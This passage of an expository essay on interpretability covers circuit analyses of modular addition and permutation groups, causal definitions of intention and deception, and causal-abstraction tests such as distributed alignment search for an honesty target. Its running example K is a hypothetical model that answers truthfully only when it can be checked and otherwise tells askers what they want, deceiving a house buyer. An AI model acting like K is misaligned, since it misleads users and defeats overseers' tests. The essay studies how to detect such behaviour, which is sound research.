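Zhong and colleagues had good reasons to call these different algorithms. The clock has to multiply its inputs together, while the pizza needs only absolute values. The formulas also predict different patterns, and two trained networks showed them. In the pizza algorithm, the two inputs should affect the output symmetrically, and the pizza network scored 99.37% on a measure of this symmetry, compared with 33.36% for the clock network. The pizza's score for the correct answer should also depend on the distance between a and b. On a measure from 0 to 1, where higher means less dependence on distance, the value was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. When the researchers gradually replaced uniform attention (equal weight on both inputs) with learned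 attention, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock.

On this description, the two circuits meet Polger and Shapiro's conditions. They compute the same function, and they differ in the very step that produces the sum. (The comparison never covered every network, though. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers had embeddings circular enough to include.)

### One algorithm for both

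*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets us split one modular sum into several smaller ones. For example, to add 60 and 41 modulo 91, which is 7 × 13, we can add their remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13. Modulo 7, the sum is 4 + 6 = 10, which leaves 3. Modulo 13, the sum is 8 + 2 = 10. The only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10, so the answer is 10.

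Each remainder picks out a coset, a set of evenly spaced numbers such as 3, 10, 17, ..., and the answer is the number that all the cosets share. A prime modulus like 59 can't be split into smaller factors, so the network uses approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers to which a neuron responds almost identically. For example, a cosine of frequency 11 equals 1 at 0, 6 and 12 when the modulus is 66, but its values at those points are 1, 0.996 and 0.98 when the modulus is 67.

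Several frequencies together narrow down the answer far better than one alone. Three of the circles in Zhong and colleagues' pizza network had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. In McCracken and colleagues' idealised formula, each frequency f adds cos(2πf(c − a − b)/n) to the score of c, where n is the modulus, so the correct answer gets 1 from each of the three frequencies, for a total of 3. An answer that is too high by 7 gets 0.99 from frequency 17, almost the same as the correct answer. But it gets −0.62 from frequency 3 and 0.19 from frequency 44, for a total of 0.56.

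McCracken and colleagues proved that few frequencies are enough. If a network has m frequencies chosen at random, the correct answer beats every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, this requires 5 frequencies for n = 59 and 9 for n = 5,900. The number grows in proportion to log n, as does the largest number of factors that the exact theorem could use. The proof assumes that each frequency contributes a clean cosine. In trained networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically, and neurons in the first layer were close to simple sums of waves. One exception is a network with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding, which uses about n/2 frequencies.

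McCracken and colleagues compare their result to breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the data in a linked list or a queue. They call their template an algorithm but place it at Marr's computational level, so calling it an algorithm does little to settle its level. Zhong and colleagues based their distinction on how the network combines its two inputs, which the template leaves out, so both papers can be right about what they describe.

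Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, reporting that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise in practice. They examined all the neurons of one frequency together and found that inputs to the first layer after attention form a disc, as the pizza formula predicts, even in a "clock" network that Zhong and colleagues had published. This is a factual correction, and the original description of that layer would be wrong at any grain. In a simpler network that keeps the two inputs separate, the representations form a torus, the surface of a ring, and the disc is a flattened projection of it.

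Some differences remain. Across 703 trained networks of each design, the neurons of the two transformer designs had slightly but significantly different distributions, and the symmetry measure still separated the designs strongly on average, though not in every case. The number of mechanisms therefore depends on what the description keeps:

| What the description keeps | Uniform and learned attention | Network with separate inputs |
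|---|---|---|
| A few frequencies that jointly pick out the sum | Same | Same as both |
| The shape of the first layer's representation | Same, mostly a disc | Different, a torus |
| Neuron distributions and symmetry between inputs | Different | Different from both |

### Two descriptions of one network

The dispute over permutation groups looks similar but had a different cause. The task is to combine two of the 120 possible reorderings of five items into one. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that networks turn each reordering into a matrix, multiply the matrices and read the answer off the product. In one network, two patterns that this theory predicts accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the output scores.

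In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same architecture on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that sort reorderings into sets called cosets, such as all the reorderings that put item 5 first. Combining enough facts of this kind identifies the answer. Most of the evidence for matrix multiplication also fitted cosets, and they could find no matrix multiplication beyond a trivial case, which tracks only whether a reordering is odd or even.

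Stander and colleagues also made a prediction that the matrix theory did not. If an input of zero to a neuron indicates membership of a coset, the network should perform better when it treats positive and negative inputs alike. The network's usual activation function turns negative inputs into zero. When they replaced it with the absolute value, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

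Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had identified real properties of individual neurons, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. Their own account combines the two properties and adds the missing structure. They tested it by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without trying every input. The proofs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and ran about three times as fast as an exhaustive check, whereas proofs based on the coset account alone guaranteed nothing for any network. Roughly half of the networks still did not fit the combined account.

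Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not fit, and got results in the same direction. Intervention results can therefore be consistent with a wrong description of the mechanism.

So the two papers had given partial descriptions of the same type of network, and counting each description as a separate realization would have produced too many mechanisms. The count can also depend on which description is used. Stander and colleagues found that circuits based on one type of subgroup matched one matrix pattern in some training runs and another pattern in others. These would count as two circuits under the matrix theory but count as one under the coset theory.

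### Writing the grain into the target

The claim that two models have the same mechanism is neither true nor false until somebody specifies the grain, meaning which differences count. Once the grain is specified, the claim is factual and researchers can get it wrong, as the work on permutations shows. An alignment target that allows "any realization" should therefore state its grain.

For the honesty target, a coarse version could count two circuits as the same if they give the same A for every combination of T, P and M (whether the model represents somebody as able to check). This ignores layers, directions and the number of components. It separates the honest H from the flatterer K, but puts C in the same class as H. A finer version also compares pushes towards P inside the circuits, which separates C from H. That difference matters to somebody who plans to train the model further, but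 not to somebody who will use it only as it is.

The grain of comparison can also be too coarse for any purpose. If the comparison covered only questions with M = 1, K would count as a realization of honesty. If the grain is too fine, every retrained model counts as a new mechanism and no evidence carries over. A sensible principle is to keep the differences that could change whether the model stays honest in its intended use, and to decide on them before looking at the circuits. Otherwise, a developer whose new model has an unfamiliar circuit could choose a grain at which the model passes.

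## Stating the target as a counterfactual dependence

The algorithmic version of the honesty target requires the answer (A) to depend on what the model represents as true (T), and not on what the asker wants to hear (P) or whether somebody seems able to check (M). A depends on one of these variables if changing that variable alone would change A. Correlation is not enough, because people often hope for things that are true, so even the answers of the honest system H will correlate with P.

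### Interventions

James Woodward, a philosopher of science, built an account of causation called interventionism on this idea. An intervention changes one variable and affects others only through it. *Explanatory autonomy* (Woodward, 2018) proposes that X causes Y in given background circumstances if and only if some intervention that changes X would change Y.

This definition refers only to variables, so a target can use it without naming a circuit. "Changing T would change the answer" means the same thing whether T is a direction in one layer or a pattern spread over ten layers.

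Woodward intended this as a minimal criterion, and it is too weak for a target as it stands. A single effective intervention is enough, so T causes A even in K, the system that flatters when nobody can check. On a question with M = 1, changing T changes K's answer. The honesty target needs a claim about every combination of values:

If somebody set T = t, P = p and M = m, the answer would be A = t.

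H satisfies this in all eight cases, but K fails in the two where M = 0 and T differs from P. The formula implies that changing T always changes the answer and that changing P or M never does.

A language model gives a score to each possible next token, and the software often picks one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked. The output will therefore sometimes be false even when the true answer has a much higher score. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, calls it "selection misattribution" to treat such an output as the model's preference. A should therefore be the answer with the highest score, not whichever one was output. Users still receive the false answers picked this way, but those are a problem of reliability, not honesty.

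### Finding the right grain

Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at targets of any shade of red and at nothing else, and it pecks at a scarlet one. The philosopher Stephen Yablo, who devised this example, held that "the target's being red caused the peck" is better than "its being scarlet caused the peck", because a cause should be proportional to its effect. It should include all the detail relevant to the effect and no more.

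Woodward agrees that the claim about red is better, but he does not think the claim about scarlet is false. Changing the target from scarlet to blue would stop the pecking, so the scarlet claim passes the minimal criterion. It is worse because it leaves out the other shades of red, which work just as well. On his version of proportionality, when causal claims about the same outcome pass the minimal criterion, we should prefer, other things being equal, the one that more fully shows what the outcome depends on.

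"The answer depends on this direction in layer 20" may be too specific, as "scarlet" is when any shade of red would have the same effect. The claim can be true of a model and still not cover medical questions, for which the model might represent truth somewhere else.

Woodward revised his criterion partly because of a counterexample in Franklin-Hall's *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* (2016). In it, a colour variable has only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at one and not the other, so the variable matches the pecking perfectly, but it leaves out how the pigeon responds to every other colour. A researcher who studies T using only obvious truths and obvious falsehoods makes the same mistake, because the results won't cover statements that the model treats as 60% likely. If the outcome is limited to yes or no, a two-valued T could be enough,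 but if the model may also answer "probably", T needs degrees. Woodward's criterion applies only after somebody has specified the outcome, and an alignment target should specify its outcome too.

Franklin-Hall's other worry is that proportionality can favour explanations at too high a level. Suppose that tickling the pigeon's chin or stimulating its cerebellum also makes it peck. "Red, or tickling, or stimulation" then covers more of the causes than "red" does, but it explains any particular peck poorly. The same problem arises for the honesty target if we define the model's "guide" as T when M = 1 and P when M = 0. K's answer always follows its guide, so K would meet a target that required only this. Woodward's reply begins by distinguishing separate variables from the values of one variable. Colour, tickling and stimulation can be treated as three variables or merged into one disjunctive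 variable, but much is lost in merging them. T and P should likewise stay separate, since an intervention could change either without the other.

Woodward's paper also introduces conditional irrelevance. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on his account, describes it as a relation between levels in which lower-level details matter, but some stop mattering once the higher-level facts are given. The shade of the target matters to the pigeon, because a change from scarlet to blue makes a difference. But given that the target is red, the particular shade of red makes no further difference. This gives a rule for writing alignment targets, which is to keep a distinction only if it makes a further difference to the outcome when the rest of the description stays fixed.

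Under this rule, the description of H omits the layer that carries T, because moving T elsewhere would not change any answer. It also omits P and M. The description of K must include them, since P still affects the answer when M = 0. The honesty target is thus itself a claim of conditional irrelevance, namely that given T, neither P nor M makes any further difference to A.

What the rule keeps depends on which outcome we consider. For example, the cancelled push towards P in the earlier model C is irrelevant to C's current answers but relevant to the answers it would give after more training.

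Proportionality permits abstract descriptions but does not require them. Woodward considers a description that lists every shade in the spectrum and marks which ones cause pecking. It captures the dependence as fully as "red" does, but less concisely. A team that monitors particular activations can therefore keep its detailed description, as long as it includes everything else that the answer depends on.

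### When a variable has no single effect

An abstract variable can also lump together states with different effects. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, give the example of total cholesterol, the sum of HDL, which lowers the rate of heart disease, and LDL, which raises it. An intervention that raises a patient's total cholesterol is ambiguous because its effect on heart disease depends on which of the two rises.

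Total cholesterol still passes Woodward's minimal criterion, because some ways of changing it make a difference. He also discusses a stricter criterion, under which all interventions that move X between two particular values must have the same effect on Y. He mostly works with the weaker one, since the stricter one makes many ordinary causal claims false. A safety target needs the stricter criterion, because it isn't enough for the answer to follow T under only some ways of changing T.

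"The model's belief" is probably ambiguous in this way, since it could mean what the model has stored about the world or what it is assuming in this conversation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a language model's beliefs change easily with context, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to role-play.

Suppose an asker writes three paragraphs that assume a useless remedy works, and then asks whether it does. The model adopts the premise and answers yes, although its stored information still implies no. This model fails the target if T is the stored information, but passes if T is the premise, because its answer depends on the premise and, once the premise is fixed, doesn't change with the asker's hopes. A sycophantic model can therefore pass if the target uses the wrong meaning of "belief".

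Total cholesterol violates what Xia and Bareinboim call the abstract invariance condition, under which two detailed states can share an abstract value only if they have the same later effects. Earlier formal definitions of abstraction assumed this condition, but it is hard to verify, and any compression of data is likely to break it. Xia and Bareinboim propose projected abstraction, which allows violations. It treats an intervention on the abstract variable as a random choice among the detailed interventions it could stand for, weighted by how often each occurs in the circumstances.

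In Xia and Bareinboim's main example, an insurer approves 90% of claims under one cheap plan and 10% under another. Company 1 sells the 90% plan four times as often as the 10% plan, and company 2 does the reverse. Putting a customer on "a cheap plan" then gives an approval rate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 at company 1 and 0.26 at company 2. They prove that an abstract model built in this way agrees with the detailed one on every causal question expressible in the abstract variables.

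The method makes the question well defined, but the answer now describes a mixture. It also adds a direct arrow from company to approval in the abstract model, which matters for honesty. The company affects approval only through the plan in the detailed model, but the abstract model needs the arrow because the company carries information about which cheap plan the customer has.

The same thing could make an honest model look dishonest. Suppose H's answers follow its stored information, and a researcher's "belief" variable lumps this together with conversational premises. When askers push for a yes, more of the cases that the researcher labels "believes yes" will be mere premises, which H ignores. With the lumped variable held fixed, H's answers will vary with P. An average over a mixture is fine for predicting what happens in a known population. For a target it is better to split the variable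 until every way of setting it to a given value has the same effect on the answer. Here that means defining T as the stored representation and adding the conversational premise as another variable that must not affect answers to sincere factual questions. (Evidence in the prompt is different, since it should change T itself.)

### Intention

The target could instead use words like "intends" and "deceives", which are closer to what people fear and also have causal definitions. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention using diagrams with three types of variable: decisions, which the agent makes; utilities, which measure what it wants; and chance variables, which cover everything else.

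They build the definition in three steps. First, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action also been guaranteed to produce the outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want the fire, so the loss of the car is a side effect.

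The next step allows for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and none of these reasons would be enough alone. An outcome counts as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that together pass the test, and no smaller set does. This condition excludes the charity's newsletter, which she also receives. The last step restricts intentions to particular circumstances. A spy who signals a submarine towards a minefield does not intend its arrival there when the signal fails and the submarine goes that way by chance.

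The core of the formal version is an inequality. An agent follows policy π and could have followed π′. It intends a minimal set of outcomes if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with those outcomes fixed as π would have produced them].

To apply this to K, we need a utility function. Suppose K gets 1 point when the asker is pleased and loses 2 when somebody catches a false answer. K's rule is then its best policy. When nobody can check, telling the asker what they want to hear scores 1 and anything else scores 0. When somebody can check and the truth is unwelcome, the truth scores 0 and a false answer that pleases them scores 1 − 2 = −1.

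When a question cannot be checked, the true answer is "no", and the asker hopes for "yes", K answers "yes". It intends to please the asker, because "no" would also earn 1 point if the asker were certain to be pleased either way. When the question can be checked and the truth is again an unwelcome "no", K answers "no". It does so to avoid being caught, because "yes" would earn more if nobody were going to catch a false answer. H, which gets a utility of 1 for answering in line with T, has neither intention.

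Nobody can directly observe a language model's utility function, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition, under which an agent intends an outcome if it would act differently once that outcome was guaranteed. They prove that the two definitions are equivalent for an agent that chooses optimally under every intervention and departs from its alternative policy only for a strict gain. They tested the behavioural definition on GPT-4 with a prompt in which someone with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. The model told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the prompt added that an ambulance was already coming, the model recommended the aspirin. Under the behavioural definition, this change is evidence that GPT-4 intended the person to get medical help.

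### Deception

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate a definition of deception from an earlier paper, *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. It needs a definition of belief, which is behavioural too. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it is false. One agent then deceives another about a proposition if:

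1. It intentionally causes the other agent's decision.
2. The other agent has a false belief about the proposition.
3. It does not itself believe the proposition.

Their example is a war game in which an army, strong nine times out of ten, chooses to defend or retreat. Its enemy wants to attack only a weak army. It attacks if it sees a retreat and holds back if the army defends. The army gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for taking the action that suits it, which for a weak army is retreating. A weak army therefore gets 2 points by defending and only 1 by retreating. If the enemy could not attack, retreating would earn 3 points, so the weak army defends in order to prevent an attack. The enemy holds back as it would from a strong army, and all three conditions are met.

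K can deceive in the same sense. Somebody who wants to buy a house asks K whether its foundations are sound. Nobody can check, and K represents them as cracked. K says they are sound, and the person happily buys the house. K intended the purchase, because if the purchase had been certain to go ahead, telling the truth would have earned K the same point. The buyer acts as they would have if they had seen sound foundations, and would have walked away if they had seen cracked ones. K does not believe the foundations are sound, since it would have given the same answer whatever it had observed.

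Now suppose the foundations are cracked but the model wrongly represents them as sound. H says "sound" and is mistaken, not deceptive, because it would have answered differently if it had seen the cracks. K also says "sound", which matches its T. By the behavioural definition K still lacks the belief, so it still deceives. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) instead requires a deceiver to privately keep an accurate representation of the facts, and holds that researchers should establish this by experiment before calling anything deception. By that standard K is not deceiving, because its private representation is wrong. K fails the honesty target under either definition, because the target concerns what the answer depends on, not whether one answer happens to match T.

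Some systems only look deceptive. Shkolnikov imagines one that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to say that it did. A quarter of the time it will trade and deny it, though nothing in the system selects the denial for its effect. Shkolnikov proposes comparing falsehoods that benefit the system, such as denying a real trade to protect the gains, with falsehoods that don't, such as confessing to a trade it never made.

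The same comparison distinguishes K from a model that says "yes" too often. Both wrongly say "yes" when the truth is "no" and the asker hopes for "yes", but only K says "no" when the truth is "yes" and the asker hopes for "no". In experiments on two families of open-weight models, Shkolnikov found deceptive-looking behaviour without the proposed mechanism behind it, but also cases in which the recipient's knowledge causally affected the model's preference for a deceptive answer.

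Asking the model afterwards what it had really thought is an unreliable way to find out T. Shkolnikov explains that the new question adds tokens and so puts the model in a new state, and its reply may reflect that state instead of the earlier one.

### Goal-directedness

A target might also require the model to pursue truthful answers, which it can do to varying degrees. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better than random guessing they can predict an agent's decisions by assuming that it optimises a given utility function. To allow for any level of competence, they take the most random policy that achieves each given level of expected utility, and then use whichever of these policies predicts the agent best.

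Their example is a mouse that has cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction assigns 80% probability to the cheese's side, for an average log-probability of −0.50. Assigning 50% to each side gives ln ½ = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

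The same calculation works for H and K if we pretend we can observe T. When all eight combinations of T, P and M are equally likely, K's answer matches T in six of them and also matches P in six.

| Goal | Questions | H | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in line with T | All eight combinations | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Answer in line with T | Only M = 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Answer in line with P | All eight combinations | 0 | 0.13 |
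| Answer in line with P | Only M = 1 | 0 | 0 |

On checkable questions, K appears to pursue the truth exactly as much as H does. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score describes behaviour only in the situations the agent meets, and that it may be misleadingly low if the agent pursues something nobody thought to measure. If the set of utility functions is flexible enough, every deterministic policy also gets a perfect score for the goal of taking the actions it takes. They therefore suggest reading the score as a measure of how much evidence of goal-directedness a set of variables provides.

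In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude, more strongly, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because the same behavior fits goals described at different levels of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry, and a goal can always take one more condition. "Answer truthfully" and "answer truthfully when somebody can check" differ by one such condition. This objection, which they extend to methods that look for goals inside a model, is a good reason not to state the honesty target in terms of the model's goal. The dependence version avoids most of this problem, because whether A would change with P and M has an answer once somebody has defined the variables.

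### What changing the surroundings cannot separate

A drawback of the behavioural definitions is that they ignore internal differences between systems that behave alike. Ward and colleagues represent an agent as a function from changes in its surroundings to the policy it adopts, so two systems with the same function have the same intentions by definition. They also have the same beliefs and deceptions, as Sahbane and colleagues define them, and the same scores for goal-directedness. These definitions therefore don't distinguish H from C. They also don't distinguish H from a version of K whose M turns to 1 whenever a tester arranges the situation, if we count only the changes the tester makes.

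More behavioural experiments help identify an agent's goal only under demanding conditions. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behaviour can in principle identify the goal if the observer sees everything and can design the environments, and if the agent optimises and generalises to new environments perfectly. According to the paper, these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models, and it probes their internal representations instead.

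Changing the prompt can also change more than the tester intended. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Read naively, their definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. They suggest that GPT-4 may instead have failed to recognise what the instructions were for until the prompt named C-4, or that it may have recognised them from the start but given more weight to harmlessness once the word appeared. The replies fit both explanations, so they don't establish whether GPT-4 knowingly gave the instructions.

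The honesty target faces the same difficulty with T. A tester outside the model can change T only by supplying evidence, and that evidence may also change what the model infers about the asker's hopes or about who can check. Setting T alone requires an intervention inside the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) extends the interventionist approach to interventions of this kind.

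## Testing whether a network implements the target: causal abstraction

The honesty target specifies what would happen to the answer if somebody set T, P and M to particular values. A network has no parts labelled T, P or M, only thousands of activations, so a tester needs a rule for deciding when a small model with named variables correctly describes a large system. Causal abstraction provides one. Geiger, Harding and Icard use it to define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm, and the same definition can be used to test whether a network meets a mechanism-based target.

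### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables together with a mechanism for each one. The mechanism F_X computes the variable X from other variables, which are its parents:

X = F_X(parents of X)

Y is a parent of X if changing Y alone, with everything else fixed, would sometimes change X. The two invented systems are both causal models. In H, the mechanism for the answer is A = T. In K, it is

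A = M·T + (1 − M)·P,

which equals T when M = 1 and P when M = 0. The answer has one parent in H and three in K, so the honesty target amounts to requiring that T be the only parent of A. A neural network is a causal model as well, with one variable for each activation and with mechanisms that the weights determine.

A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant:

F_X = x

X now takes the value x whatever values its parents take, and everything downstream of X is computed as usual. If two hard interventions act on different variables, their order makes no difference. If they act on the same variable, the later one overrides the earlier.

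### When two models agree

Let N be the network and G the small, high-level model. The translation map τ takes a complete state of the network and returns the values of G's variables. A second map, ω, takes an intervention on the network and returns the corresponding intervention on G. Write Run(N_i) for the state that the network ends up in after intervention i. Then G is an exact transformation of N if

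τ(Run(N_i)) = Run(G_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In words, there are two ways to get from an intervention on the network to a state of the small model. One can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and run the small model. Both have to give the same answer every time.

The phrase "that ω covers" is important because if ω covers only changes to the input, and every input is a quiz question with M = 1, then A = T describes K perfectly. The probabilistic version of the definition has a similar problem. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, cite Beckers and Halpern's warning that an unfortunate choice of probabilities can hide a mismatch between the mechanisms. To fix this, Beckers and Halpern proposed a stronger relation, which must hold for every distribution over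 the circumstances in which the low-level system runs.

Exact transformation places few limits on τ. A constructive abstraction is stricter, because each high-level variable must have units of its own. For every variable X in G, the researcher chooses a set of units Π_X, which no other variable may share, and a function π_X that turns their values into a value of X:

X = π_X(values of the units in Π_X)

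The value of each variable X is a function of X's units alone. These functions together make up τ, and ω covers the interventions that set all of a variable's units at once. G is a constructive abstraction of N if it is an exact transformation of N under τ and ω. Some units may belong to no variable.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) prove in *Causal Abstraction* that every map of this kind breaks down into three steps: dropping some variables, merging groups of variables into single ones, and merging values that are equivalent in the description. These steps are where somebody has to decide which differences between mechanisms matter.

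### A network of thirteen variables

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the definition with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one pair matches.

A circuit of three XNOR gates solves it. An XNOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 when they differ. With inputs x1 to x4, each 0 or 1, the circuit computes

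B1 = XNOR(x1, x2), B2 = XNOR(x3, x4), Z = XNOR(B1, B2).

The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each and one output, which makes thirteen variables. ReLU is a function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest alone. The weights are the coefficients in these formulas:

- U1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and U2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- U3 = ReLU(x3 − x4) and U4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)
- R1 = ReLU(U1 + U2 − U3 − U4)
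- R2 = ReLU(−U1 − U2 + U3 + U4)
- R3 = ReLU(U1 + U2)
- R4 = ReLU(U3 + U4)
- Y = ReLU(R1 + R2 − 0.99·R3 − 0.99·R4)

The sum U1 + U2 is the distance between x1 and x2, and U3 + U4 is the distance between x3 and x4. R1 + R2 is the gap between those two distances. (With inputs of 0 and 1, that gap alone would settle the answer. The terms with 0.99 matter if the inputs can be any numbers, because both pairs might then differ, but by different amounts.)

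Nothing in these formulas looks like an XNOR gate, but the circuit is a constructive abstraction of the network under this map:

| Variable in the circuit | Units in the network | How to read off its value |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3, x4 | The four inputs | Unchanged |
| B1 | U1 and U2 | 1 if they are equal, otherwise 0 |
| B2 | U3 and U4 | 1 if they are equal, otherwise 0 |
| Z | Y | 1 if Y is 0 or less, otherwise 0 |
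| None | R1, R2, R3, R4 | Unmapped |

In the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second does not. Setting B1 to 0 for this input means setting U1 to 1 and U2 to 0 in the network.

| | B1, B2 | Z | U1 to U4 | R1 to R4 | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 |
| After | 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 |

In the circuit, B1 and B2 are now equal, so Z changes from 0 to 1. In the network, Y falls from 0.01 to 0, which the map translates into the same change in Z. Setting U1 to 0 and U2 to 1 would have worked equally well, since only their sum affects the next layer. Both settings count as B1 = 0, so they must have the same effects for an intervention on B1 to be unambiguous.

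The agreement does not hold for every value the units could be set to. Suppose we set U1 and U2 both to 5 and leave U3 and U4 at 0. U1 and U2 are equal, so the map gives B1 = 1. B2 is also 1, so the circuit gives Z = 1. But the network computes R1 = 10 and R3 = 10, so Y = 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which translates as Z = 0. No real input can produce this state, because every real input leaves at least one of U1 and U2 at 0. The map therefore has to be undefined there. *Causal Abstraction* takes this approach for intermediate variables, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that for neural networks it may be more natural to consider only interventions whose values arise in the model.

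### Swapping values between inputs

An interchange intervention uses only such values. The tester runs the network on one input, the source, and copies the values of X's units into a run on another input, the base. The tester then makes the same swap in the high-level model and compares its output with the network's. The intervention on B1 was an interchange intervention with base (1, 1, 0, 1). Its source could be (1, 0, 0, 0), for example, since that input gives U1 = 1 and U2 = 0.

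Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps for which the outputs agree:

IIA = (swaps where the network's translated output equals the high-level model's output) / (all swaps tested)

If the source input is always the same as the base input, a swap changes nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy. Quiz scores are therefore a weak special case of IIA.

The thirteen-variable network is small enough to test completely. Its 16 inputs give 256 pairs of base and source for B1 and another 256 for B2. A larger hand-built network in *Causal Abstraction* does the same task with three possible shapes in each of the four positions. Its 81 inputs give 6,561 pairs for each intermediate variable and 531,441 ways to take the two intermediate variables from different sources. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues provide code that confirms the match. A language model has far too many possible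 inputs to test completely, so testers can only check a sample.

### Finding the variable in a trained network

People built those two networks by hand so that each variable would have its own units. Training rarely produces anything so tidy. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give a small example of what happens instead, in which a network decides whether two inputs are both 1 but stores them rotated by 20 degrees:

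y1 = 0.94·x1 + 0.34·x2
y2 = −0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

The network then undoes the rotation and checks whether x1 + x2 = 2. Suppose the base is (0, 1), and a tester wants to give it the value of x1 from the source (1, 1). Both inputs then count as 1, so the output should change to 1. If the tester copies only y1, the units hold (1.28, 0.94). Undoing the rotation gives x1 = 0.88 and x2 = 1.32, which add up to 2.20, so the network outputs 0. The swap fails even though the network contains x1 exactly. The tester should have copied the component along the direction (0.94, −0.34), which would have put the units at (1.28, 0.60), their state on a real input of (1, 1).

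If the variable lies along a single direction q of length 1, the correct swap is

h′ = h_b + (q·h_s − q·h_b)·q,

where h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and the source. In words, keep the base's activations, except for the component along q, which comes from the source. A variable may also need several directions, which together form a subspace.

Nobody knows q in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which searches for q in four steps.

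1. Propose a high-level model, and choose a place in the network where one of its variables might be, such as one layer at the last token of the question.
2. Fix the size of the subspace, that is, how many directions the variable may occupy.
3. Train a rotation of the activations. For each pair of base and source, swap the chosen number of rotated coordinates, compare the network's output with the one the high-level model gives for the same swap, and adjust the rotation to bring them closer. The network's own weights stay frozen.
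4. Measure IIA on pairs that took no part in the training.

Before DAS, researchers searched by brute force through hand-picked alignments. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried both that approach and DAS on a network they had trained on the task with two pairs. They could not find the XNOR circuit by assigning sets of units to its variables, but they found it after rotating a hidden layer.

In the second step, the researcher guesses the size of the subspace and sets it by hand, both in the original method and in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns how much of the rotated space to assign to each variable, and applied it to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. Researchers still use the method. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, trains rotations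 of this kind on a Llama model to test how the model reasons about cyclic concepts.

The fourth step guards against a rotation that works only for the pairs it was trained on. Geiger, Harding and Icard warn that this danger grows as search tools become more powerful, because a variable may exist only on the narrow range of inputs that researchers used to find it. Held-out pairs of the same kind would not reveal this. For the honesty target, researchers who train a rotation on history questions should therefore also test it on medical ones.

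DAS also assumes that each variable occupies a linear subspace, as Bau Lab's *Distributed Alignment Search* explains. Some such assumption is necessary because Sutter and colleagues proved that, if the translation map is unrestricted, then under mild conditions a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it.

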